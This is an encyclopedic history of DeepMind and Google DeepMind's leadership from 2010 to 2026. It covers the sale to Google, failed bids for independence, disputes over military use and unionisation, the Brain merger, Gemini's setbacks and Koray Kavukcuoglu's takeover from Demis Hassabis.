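# The leadership of DeepMind and Google DeepMind, 2010 to 2026

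## The founding of DeepMind and the conditions of its sale to Google

DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own deep-learning team, to form Google DeepMind. The lab built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It now also builds Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose AI models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in its early days, has run the lab since August 2026 as a senior vice president under Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its holding company, Alphabet. Hassabis, the lab's chief executive until then, is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis told the staff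 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would advise Kavukcuoglu and work on strategy.

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, rather than a program that can only play chess or rank search results. Legg and Hassabis, two of the lab's leaders, have different thresholds for AGI. Legg would call a system a minimal AGI once it can do the mental tasks that people can typically do. Hassabis would require it to do everything the human brain has been shown to do, including work like Einstein's, so Legg could announce AGI some years before Hassabis would.

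### The founders

Hassabis was a strong junior chess player who designed computer games, ran his own games studio and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. At DeepMind he was chief executive and set the direction of the research. Legg, a New Zealander who had worked on the theory of machine intelligence, became the lab's chief scientist. With his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals across a wide range of environments, giving more weight to simple environments than to complicated ones. The definition applies to any agent, human or not, and extends beyond the human level, so it quickly raises the question of machines far more intelligent than people. Suleyman was not a scientist. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked in conflict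 resolution. He ran the applied side of DeepMind, including its work with British hospitals, until he moved to a policy job at Google at the end of 2019.

Hassabis and Legg met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research centre at University College London. In 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg gave a lecture on the danger of superintelligent machines, a subject that few academics took up at the time.

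Much of what outsiders know about these years comes from *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis and DeepMind. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, which makes the book the fullest account of the sale but also means that it mostly gives Hassabis's side of his disputes with others. A *Book review* on the discussion forum LessWrong describes most of the book as carefully researched, with small errors such as confusing two institutes whose names both include "Future of".

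According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that AGI would be safest if a single team built it. He shared this assumption with the enthusiasts who talked about a coming technological singularity, though he never belonged to their circle. He imagined an elite group of scientists working on nothing else in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. Believing that one careful team should get there first gave him a reason to want a very rich backer and to care a great deal about who controlled the team.

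### Why a company that wanted AGI sold itself

DeepMind sold to Google mainly because it needed money. It had raised enough to start in 2010, when the venture capitalist Peter Thiel was comfortable backing it, partly because so few other people believed in AGI. Elon Musk and the programmer Jaan Tallinn also invested. But researchers and computing power cost more every year, and the company had almost no revenue. By late 2012 Thiel would invest no further. The LessWrong reviewer reports that he objected to the price and thought the field had become too mainstream, which was a strange view in 2012.

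Hassabis disliked fundraising and the time it took from research, but he was not keen on joining Google either. *Book review* finds two ambitions in Mallaby's portrait of him, to be a great scientist and to be the person in control when machine intelligence arrives. It interprets the 2014 sale as a choice between them, in which Hassabis put the science first and gave up a good deal of control.

The same reviewer concludes that DeepMind could have stayed independent, though with difficulty, because OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright. The comparison is a little unfair to the founders, since both labs raised their largest sums after investors had seen from language models what the money could buy. In 2013, the best DeepMind could show investors was a program that played old Atari games.

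DeepMind's game-playing program, which Kavukcuoglu helped develop, received the pixels on the screen and the score, but not the rules. For each possible joystick move, its neural network estimated the total score that would follow. The program usually took the move with the highest estimate, then corrected that estimate using the points it had won and its estimate for the next screen. With repeated play, it outscored human players at Pong, Breakout and Enduro. The same method worked unchanged on game after game, and a buyer interested in AGI would notice this generality.

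### The bidding

Musk may have set off the auction by boasting about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Page told Hassabis that he could perhaps build a company on the scale of Google, but that it would take up most of his working life, and he could instead use Google to go straight for AGI. This was hard for Hassabis to answer, because he regarded the company as a means to the research. According to the LessWrong reviewer's summary, the decisive point for him was that Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

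Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned the offer down after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. If the account is right, Hassabis was choosing an owner based on their beliefs about AI. That is a sensible test as long as the owner stays in charge, but Page handed the running of Google to Pichai in 2015. Mallaby describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai by about 2017, when Pichai was focused on nearer-term things.

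Musk also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 but failed. Accounts conflict on whether he or Google promised the lab more autonomy. Without Thiel, it was also doubtful that Musk could raise enough money. He resented the refusal, and his resentment became relevant again a year later.

DeepMind in 2013 was little more than a team of researchers, and Google valued it by putting a price on each one. If the researchers disliked the terms, they could go elsewhere, leaving Google with little of value. DeepMind could therefore make demands of one of the richest firms in the world despite being short of cash. Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Mallaby gives the price as $650 million; figures in press reports at the time ranged upward from $400 million.

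### The conditions

Besides the money, the founders asked that DeepMind stay in London, that nobody use its technology for military purposes, and that an ethics and safety board, made up partly of outsiders, oversee the technology. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, found the board hard to accept. It would probably trouble a buyer more than the other conditions, because it would let people from outside the company judge what Google did with a business it had just bought. An office in London costs little, and Google had only a small military business in 2014, so keeping DeepMind out of that field meant giving up almost no existing revenue. Google agreed to the board anyway. Neither side has published the terms, and outsiders cannot check what the founders could have done if Google broke them. The founders became Google employees after the sale,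 which made it awkward for them to enforce the terms against the company.

The London condition has held. The lab still has its headquarters in the city, and in the summer of 2026 it moved into Platform 37, Google's new building at King's Cross. Whether the lab's decisions are still made in London is disputed. In the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson denied it and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in London. Power could move to California even if they stayed, because the condition covers only where the lab is based.

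### The board meets once, at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. They heard DeepMind's plans, but the meeting ended without any conclusions. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, and Hoffman helped fund it.

Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and they then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". OpenAI also ended the hope of a single careful team, which was perhaps the greater loss for Hassabis.

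Mallaby's 30 hours with Hassabis matter most in this part of the account, and Musk's reasons should also be considered. Musk had often said that he feared a large corporation would control AI. He had also quarrelled with Page, who told him at a party that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. If Page, whose company owned DeepMind, really believed this, Musk might have seen a competitor as a safety measure. But Mallaby reports that Musk was still bitter about his failed bid and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had once worked on. Musk has since merged his own AI company into SpaceX, which suggests that he now objects less to corporate control.

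Whoever was in the right, the board could not continue once its outside members had started a competing lab, because DeepMind could hardly go on telling them its plans. Outside members had to know enough about AI to judge those plans and be important enough for Google to listen to them, and in 2015 the people who met both requirements were the same people who might start such a lab.

Google and DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, so for years the public could not tell whether any oversight was taking place. In October 2017 DeepMind started a research team on the ethics of AI, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the advisers to the wider programme. The team could publish papers but had no say over what DeepMind's parent company sold. By then the founders were seeking a more ambitious remedy, legal independence from Google.

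### From no military use to any lawful purpose

The limit on military use lasted longer, though in altered form. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software analysed drone footage. Google responded by publishing AI Principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Google's pledge looked like a gain for DeepMind's founders, because a limit similar to the one they had won for their lab now covered the whole company. But their condition had ruled out military use as such, while the pledge ruled out only weapons. Pichai said in 2018 that Google would go on working with armed forces in fields such as cybersecurity and training. Google could also rewrite the pledge without anyone else's agreement, because it was part of the company's own published principles and not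 a term of sale between two parties.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis explained the new principles in a post on Google's blog, written with James Manyika, a senior vice president at the company. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology as widespread as the mobile phone. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, amid increasingly complex geopolitics, and held that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people, helps growth and supports national security. Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

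This is a reasonable case for selling AI to democratic governments, but a much weaker one for dropping the pledge, since a company can help a democracy in many ways and still decline to build weapons for it, as Google had done since 2018. Hassabis's public support for lifting the ban in 2025 was a large change from 2014, when he made it a condition of the sale that the military would not use DeepMind's technology.

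The practical consequence came in April 2026, when Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reached such agreements with seven AI firms. Anthropic was the exception because it would not give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nolan reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A lab could therefore refuse if it accepted the consequences, but by 2026 DeepMind's founders were in no position to make that choice, because Gemini was Google's product and Google decided whether to sign the contract.

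### The staff response

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They were a small fraction of Google's workforce, and Nolan notes that many employees barely noticed the Pentagon deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that the restrictions in the contract were "meaningless weasel words" and that he was ashamed to be associated with the lab. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. He had argued against it internally for months and tried unsuccessfully to win over Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

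Several employees besides Turner have said publicly that they resigned over the deal, as Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a physicist and DeepMind researcher, left because she believed that the lab's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She also published her employment contract, which barred her from disparaging DeepMind for life. The company is now looking to amend such clauses retroactively, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). However, staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the loss of several famous researchers in the summer of 2026 to rivals' offers, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at falling behind.

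Some of the London staff stayed and organised. Nolan traces their union drive to the change of principles in February 2025, and Steinhorn's sources also stress the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. In early May 2026 DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 per cent to ask for recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. CWU made the request jointly with another union, Unite. According to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), staff want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. The second demand is close to what Suleyman and his co-founders had asked of Google twelve years earlier.

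Google first responded through a spokesperson, who told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which is correct in the sense that only union members had voted. On 19 May the lab's leadership turned down voluntary recognition and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. This opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the parties could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent body that can impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the unions would represent. Google said that it was negotiating in good faith.

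The limited scope of recognition is a harder obstacle. Google had declined a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to its spokesperson in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). British law limits bargaining to the same subjects when the state imposes recognition. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now relies on this limit, arguing that staff may negotiate over hours and holidays but have no right to bargain over which contracts the company takes or which technologies they work on. If that argument holds, the union could win its ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over contracts with the Pentagon.

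The organisers' main strength, like the founders' in 2013, is that Google cannot easily replace the staff involved. Steinhorn's article in a newsletter from The Worker Agency describes managers who are anxious about resignations and reluctant to push too hard. But it relies largely on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, who have every reason to think their side is strong, so the vote will be a better test. The vote had not taken place by 1 December 2026. Its result will cover about 1,200 London employees, and the organisers hope more than half will vote.

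## The attempt to win independence from Google, and Suleyman's departure

In 2015, the year the ethics and safety board held its only meeting, Google itself suggested that DeepMind might become a separate company. Larry Page was then creating Alphabet and turning ventures outside Google's main business, such as the internet provider Google Fiber, into semi-independent companies under it. DeepMind looked like a natural candidate because it did long-term research and earned very little. The founders took up the idea, and the talks, code-named Project Mario, continued in various forms until 2021. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Mallaby's book.

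### The nine-member board

Alphabet would still have owned the shares after a spin-out and could have replaced the directors, so the founders would not have had control. They therefore proposed a "3-3-3" board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have won a contested vote without the support of at least two independents. A company's board normally appoints the chief executive and approves the budget, so the independents would have had a say in the lab's everyday business as well as in what happened to AGI.

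By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft a contract. They never completed the deal. Pichai, who had taken over Google in the reorganisation, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Google could manage without Google Fiber, but search, translation and speech recognition already relied on machine learning. After a spin-out, Pichai would have depended on a company he did not run for some of his most important research.

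Page had bought DeepMind and was sympathetic to it, but Pichai would have had to deal with the consequences of a separation. That probably explains why Google suggested one in 2015 and resisted it a year later.

### A company without shareholders

The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside backers, more than seven times what Google had paid for the company. Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Hoffman had also backed OpenAI, and Hassabis's willingness to take his money suggests how few people could invest that much.

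The founders wanted to turn DeepMind into what they called a global interest company, which would have no shareholders, pay no dividends and follow a charter. They had in mind a company limited by guarantee, a legal form common among British charities and clubs. An ordinary company issues shares, and whoever holds most of them can choose the directors and collect most of the profit. A company limited by guarantee instead has members, who each promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. They can vote but have no shares to sell, and the company's articles (its written constitution) normally forbid it to pay them any profit.

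Nobody could have bought DeepMind in this form, and no investor could have pressed it for a return. But control of DeepMind and the safety of its charter would still have depended on who its members were, because under British law members can usually rewrite a company's articles with a three-quarters majority.

It also makes raising money harder, because a backer can give or lend to such a company but cannot buy a stake in it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 but set up a for-profit arm in 2019, because it needed far more money for computing than donors were likely to give. DeepMind would probably have needed more than $5 billion before long, and it is hard to see who would have donated that much.

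In June 2017 the founders announced the plan to their staff, perhaps hoping that Google would find it awkward to break a promise they had made publicly to their own researchers. Google rejected the plan within days, and the announcement mainly showed the whole lab that Google could overrule the founders.

### Why the threat to leave was weak

Hassabis and Suleyman could leave, but they could not take DeepMind with them, because Google owned the company, its contracts and its intellectual property. A new lab would have started with Hoffman's pledge and its staff's knowledge, but without AlphaGo's code. Google therefore had much less to lose from a walkout than in 2013, and it also had a second strong AI team, Google Brain.

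The founders had some leverage. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843 that drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, reported that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google preferred to have them working at DeepMind than at Facebook. The lab's successes also gave Google good publicity when it badly needed some. But the founders and early employees had to stay for several years to collect all their money from the sale, and one source suggested that Alphabet had pushed back the date for the founders by two years.

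Hodson also revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. A person familiar with the deal said it gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. Another source said all three founders sat on that board. If this is right, the founders had a much stronger legal position than the board's single meeting suggests.

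The agreement covered only AGI, which DeepMind had not built. Google could still direct everything the lab made before then, which by 2017 was what Pichai cared about. Somebody would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. Legg and Hassabis themselves disagree on that, and Google, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had strong reason to prefer the stricter definition.

### The case for each side

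The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build, people familiar with the plans told the Wall Street Journal. This was their best argument, and it held even if Google behaved well. A well-meaning owner can change its mind or replace its chief executive, as Google had done. An owner would also find it easier to give up control of AGI before anyone knew what it was worth.

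Google's reply was mostly about money. It had bought DeepMind at a price the founders accepted and had funded it ever since. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, after spending £200 million on staff, and it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, also made the point that AlphaGo and AlphaFold might not have been possible without a rich owner.

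Google could also have asked who would oversee an independent DeepMind. A company without shareholders answers mainly to its members and its board, and the founders were asking for a third of the board seats. They had good reasons to distrust corporate control of AGI, but they offered less reason to trust them with that control. I find their argument about who should control AGI better than Google's, but it gave Google no strong reason to hand over a company it owned.

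### The 2018 terms and the health unit

Talks resumed, and in 2018 the two sides had a new term sheet under which DeepMind would receive $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was about four times the lab's loss in 2017. The money would have solved the founders' largest problem, but Google would have paid for a decade of research on its most important technology while giving up the right to direct it.

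These terms never became a contract either. Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense after all the money Google had invested, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). Pichai's 2016 objection had also grown stronger, since Google's products used more AI every year.

In November 2018 Google moved to take over DeepMind Health, which showed how easily it could absorb part of DeepMind. Suleyman had launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 and built it into a team of about 100 people. Its first product, the Streams app, warned doctors about patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The work needed hospital records, so Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology. In July 2017 Britain's data regulator found that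 the Royal Free Hospital in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records, and Suleyman apologised.

The panel could criticise DeepMind in public but could not give it orders. Mike Bracken, a member, resigned in December 2017 because he suspected the panel was window-dressing. Hodson reports, citing several people familiar with the event, that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed at the request. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. If the account is right, Suleyman refused his own panel the kind of power he was asking Google to give to independent directors. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it as more radical than Bracken acknowledged, because its members had no duty of confidentiality to DeepMind.

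Google then announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products. This answered only part of the complaint, because Streams itself was becoming a Google service. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that Suleyman also lost the day-to-day running of the unit.

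### The end of the talks

Much less is public about the negotiations from 2019 to 2021. DeepMind's losses rose to £477 million in 2019. In December of that year Page, the founders' most powerful sympathiser, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai, who had objected to the spin-out, took over the role while continuing to run Google. It is not clear what Google offered after 2018, if anything, or whether the founders got something in return for giving up the attempt.

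Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort to win independence was over, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in May. DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "of course" explored different structures within Alphabet over the years, and that it had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The statement makes several years of bargaining sound like routine planning, but it does not contradict the Journal's report.

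Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had asked instead for a board on which Google's people would be a minority. The board was the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's highest review body. Suleyman, by then a Google employee, already sat on it, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. The Journal did not report what had happened to the older ethics board or its rights over AGI.

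### Suleyman's departure

Suleyman had left DeepMind before the talks ended. Bloomberg revealed on 21 August 2019 that he was on leave, and a DeepMind spokeswoman said only that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". Many people expected him to return, but in December he took a policy job at Google.

The reason came out in January 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Google and DeepMind confirmed that employees had raised concerns about his management style and that an outside lawyer had helped investigate them. They would not disclose the lawyer's conclusions. They said that, as a result, Suleyman had undertaken professional training and was not managing large teams, according to The Standard's *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, which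 carried CNBC's report. He told the Journal that he accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard", and he apologised "unequivocally" to those affected.

Business Insider published a more serious account that August, which Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarises. Employees had complained for years of bullying and public humiliation by Suleyman, and at least two incidents reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist who had sat on the health review panel, said that such claims needed to be taken seriously but that she was still a fan of his.

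Google had meanwhile made Suleyman a vice-president. The two companies described the post as an "individual contributor role" on AI policy and regulation, which means a senior job without a team to run. No public evidence links his removal to Project Mario. But DeepMind lost the founder who had pressed hardest for outside oversight, about 20 months before Google ended the talks.

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 for the venture capital firm Greylock, as Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reported. That spring, he and Hoffman, a Greylock partner, helped found Inflection AI, which built a chatbot called Pi. They set up the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit.

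In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, along with several of Inflection's top engineers and researchers. British regulators examined the hiring as a possible merger, according to ABC News' *Microsoft faces UK competition investigation over hiring of AI startup's founder*, and cleared it that September. Inflection's charter bound the company to a public purpose, but it could not stop its best-known people from leaving for Microsoft.

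Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*), but his job has changed. Jacob Andreou now leads Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (Herrera, 2026, *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy*).

### Influence instead of structure

Mallaby reports that Hassabis and Suleyman both concluded from these years that a person with influence inside the company does more for safety than a governance structure. For Hassabis, this meant being present when Google made its decisions.

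The history of AI ethics boards gives them some support. DeepMind's own board met once. In 2019 Google created an outside advisory council on AI and closed it little more than a week later, after critics attacked one member's views and another member resigned (ITPro, *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*). Staying inside Google also brought DeepMind secure funding. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes a parent company that "prints cash" as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

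Most of these bodies could only advise, and Google never allowed the 3-3-3 board, so their failure is weak evidence against a board with binding votes. OpenAI is a better test, because its nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. So Hassabis has a point even about boards with legal power, because employees and investors who are ready to leave can force them to back down.

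His alternative is vulnerable because it depends on one person keeping his position. Suleyman lost his at DeepMind because of complaints about how he treated staff, not because he was wrong about oversight. Hassabis considered leaving Google before the 2023 merger, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, and he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

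A leader's influence can also fail while he is still in the job. Hassabis was running the lab when Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, and he publicly defended the change. Outsiders cannot tell whether he argued for something stricter in private or changed his mind. A board with a charter would at least have had a written rule to apply.

Several engineers now worry that the firewall between DeepMind and Google is breaking down without Hassabis in charge, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy under the new structure. That may prove true, but Google is no more bound by this assurance than it was by its pledge on weapons.

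## The merger with Google Brain and the handover to Koray Kavukcuoglu

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain on 20 April 2023, two years after refusing to let the lab go. The immediate cause was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", as Nolan recounts. *Playing catch up in A.I* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

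Google's own researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, but the company had split its people and chips between two labs that each trained large language models. The quality of such a model depends heavily on how much computing power goes into a single training run, so two labs with half the chips each tend to produce weaker models than one lab with all of them. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that a single team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis (2023) added in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the labs needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions.

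Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, in charge of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research, which stayed separate under James Manyika. Dean was also to lead the most important technical projects, starting with the series of models for text, images and sound that became Gemini. He reported to Pichai, so Hassabis did not manage the person leading his lab's main project. This probably made the merger easier for Brain's researchers to accept, but it left nobody below Pichai with clear authority over Gemini.

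Hassabis's authority grew over the next year and a half. In February 2024 Google had to suspend Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers. Hassabis demanded more control after this and got it, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026). That April Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was consolidating more of its AI teams, and in October it moved the Gemini app team into his lab, citing speed as the reason in *The AI opportunity*. Hassabis, who had once asked for independence from Google, now had more authority inside the company than ever before, but he was also responsible for a consumer product and its deadlines.

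### Kavukcuoglu, Ibrahim and Legg

Koray Kavukcuoglu was born in Turkey and studied at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He started DeepMind's deep-learning team and led the work on DQN, the Atari-playing program that helped to attract Google. He also led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech by predicting each sample of a sound wave from the samples before it. Google put WaveNet into its voice assistant in 2017, an early use of DeepMind's research in a Google product.

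The merger gave Kavukcuoglu authority over people from both labs. Hassabis put him in charge of a new scientific board that oversaw the direction of research, and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, began reporting to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu later became chief technology officer. In June 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). His task was to get Gemini into Google's products faster. He moved from London to California and reported to Hassabis for the lab and to Pichai for the products.

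Lila Ibrahim ran much of the lab's non-research work. She is an electrical engineer who had worked at Intel and the online-course company Coursera, and she had no formal background in AI when she became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018 (Royle, 2026). Her departments included legal affairs, communications, government relations, and ethics and responsibility, according to the Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*. She also co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviews the lab's projects against Google's AI Principles. The council did not control those principles, so the standard it applied changed when Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

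Ibrahim, formerly chief operating officer, became chief AI readiness officer in January 2026, according to Stackforce's career profile *Lila Ibrahim*. AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) describes her work as now focused on preparing institutions and societies for AI, which is a more outward-looking job than running the lab's departments.

Shane Legg is chief AGI scientist, a post he kept through the 2026 changes. He leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies extreme risks from future systems and recommends safety measures. This lets him advise on the subject he has worked on longest, but others are responsible for developing and releasing Gemini.

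### Gemini takes the lead and loses it

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed every rival model. OpenAI then declared a code red of its own. The lab had started far behind ChatGPT, so this success suggests that the merger worked, at least as a way to build a strong model.

The lead did not last. In May 2026 Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship, and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model at the start of August. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on seven people who knew about Gemini's development, Cai wrote that internal tests had shown Gemini still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put the coding gap at roughly six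 months. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's best released model also ranked behind models from xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on his firm's overall index.

An AI agent that can write and run code can also organise files, prepare documents and do other office work. Anthropic and OpenAI had turned their coding tools into products for general use. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had missed this in the summer of 2025, when it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

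Two of Cai's sources said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. Four complained that Google's bureaucracy slowed its releases. The shortage had little to do with who ran the lab, since Google's products and cloud customers wanted the same chips. The disagreements reflect more on the lab's leadership, because Google had merged its labs partly to simplify decisions, and three years later Gemini still had several leaders who could not agree on its priorities.

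Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026, and two said that Hassabis had begun handing Gemini to his deputies soon after the project started in 2023. If they are right, Kavukcuoglu was in charge both when Gemini 3 took the lead and when Google neglected coding, so Gemini's record is poor evidence that replacing Hassabis with him would fix the problem. Hassabis, who was chief executive throughout, was still responsible for his choice of deputies and for how closely he supervised them.

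Some staff found Hassabis distant. One engineer said they had never seen him walk around the Gemini area, unlike Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had come out of retirement to work on AI. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Both accounts could be true if Hassabis was in the offices but didn't spend time with the Gemini team.

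In a single week in June 2026, the lab lost two of its best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Shazeer co-led Gemini and co-invented the transformer. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought him back from his start-up. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

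Google offered large retention bonuses, but they did little for exhausted staff. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab always had to catch up. Some people at the company told Axios that low morale had contributed to Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay. Shazeer's departure hurt Gemini most directly, but Jumper's was perhaps a worse sign for Hassabis, because Jumper did the kind of science Hassabis cared about most.

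### The changes of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis announced the handover in notes to staff at the end of the London working day. Many employees learned of it only when it became public. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and remained Google's chief AI architect. Pichai and Hassabis gave him control of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

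Hassabis gave up day-to-day management. He chairs the lab, serves as Alphabet's chief scientist, and still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, to which he planned to give more time. He also works with Pichai on what he called in his note "strategic and global AGI matters".

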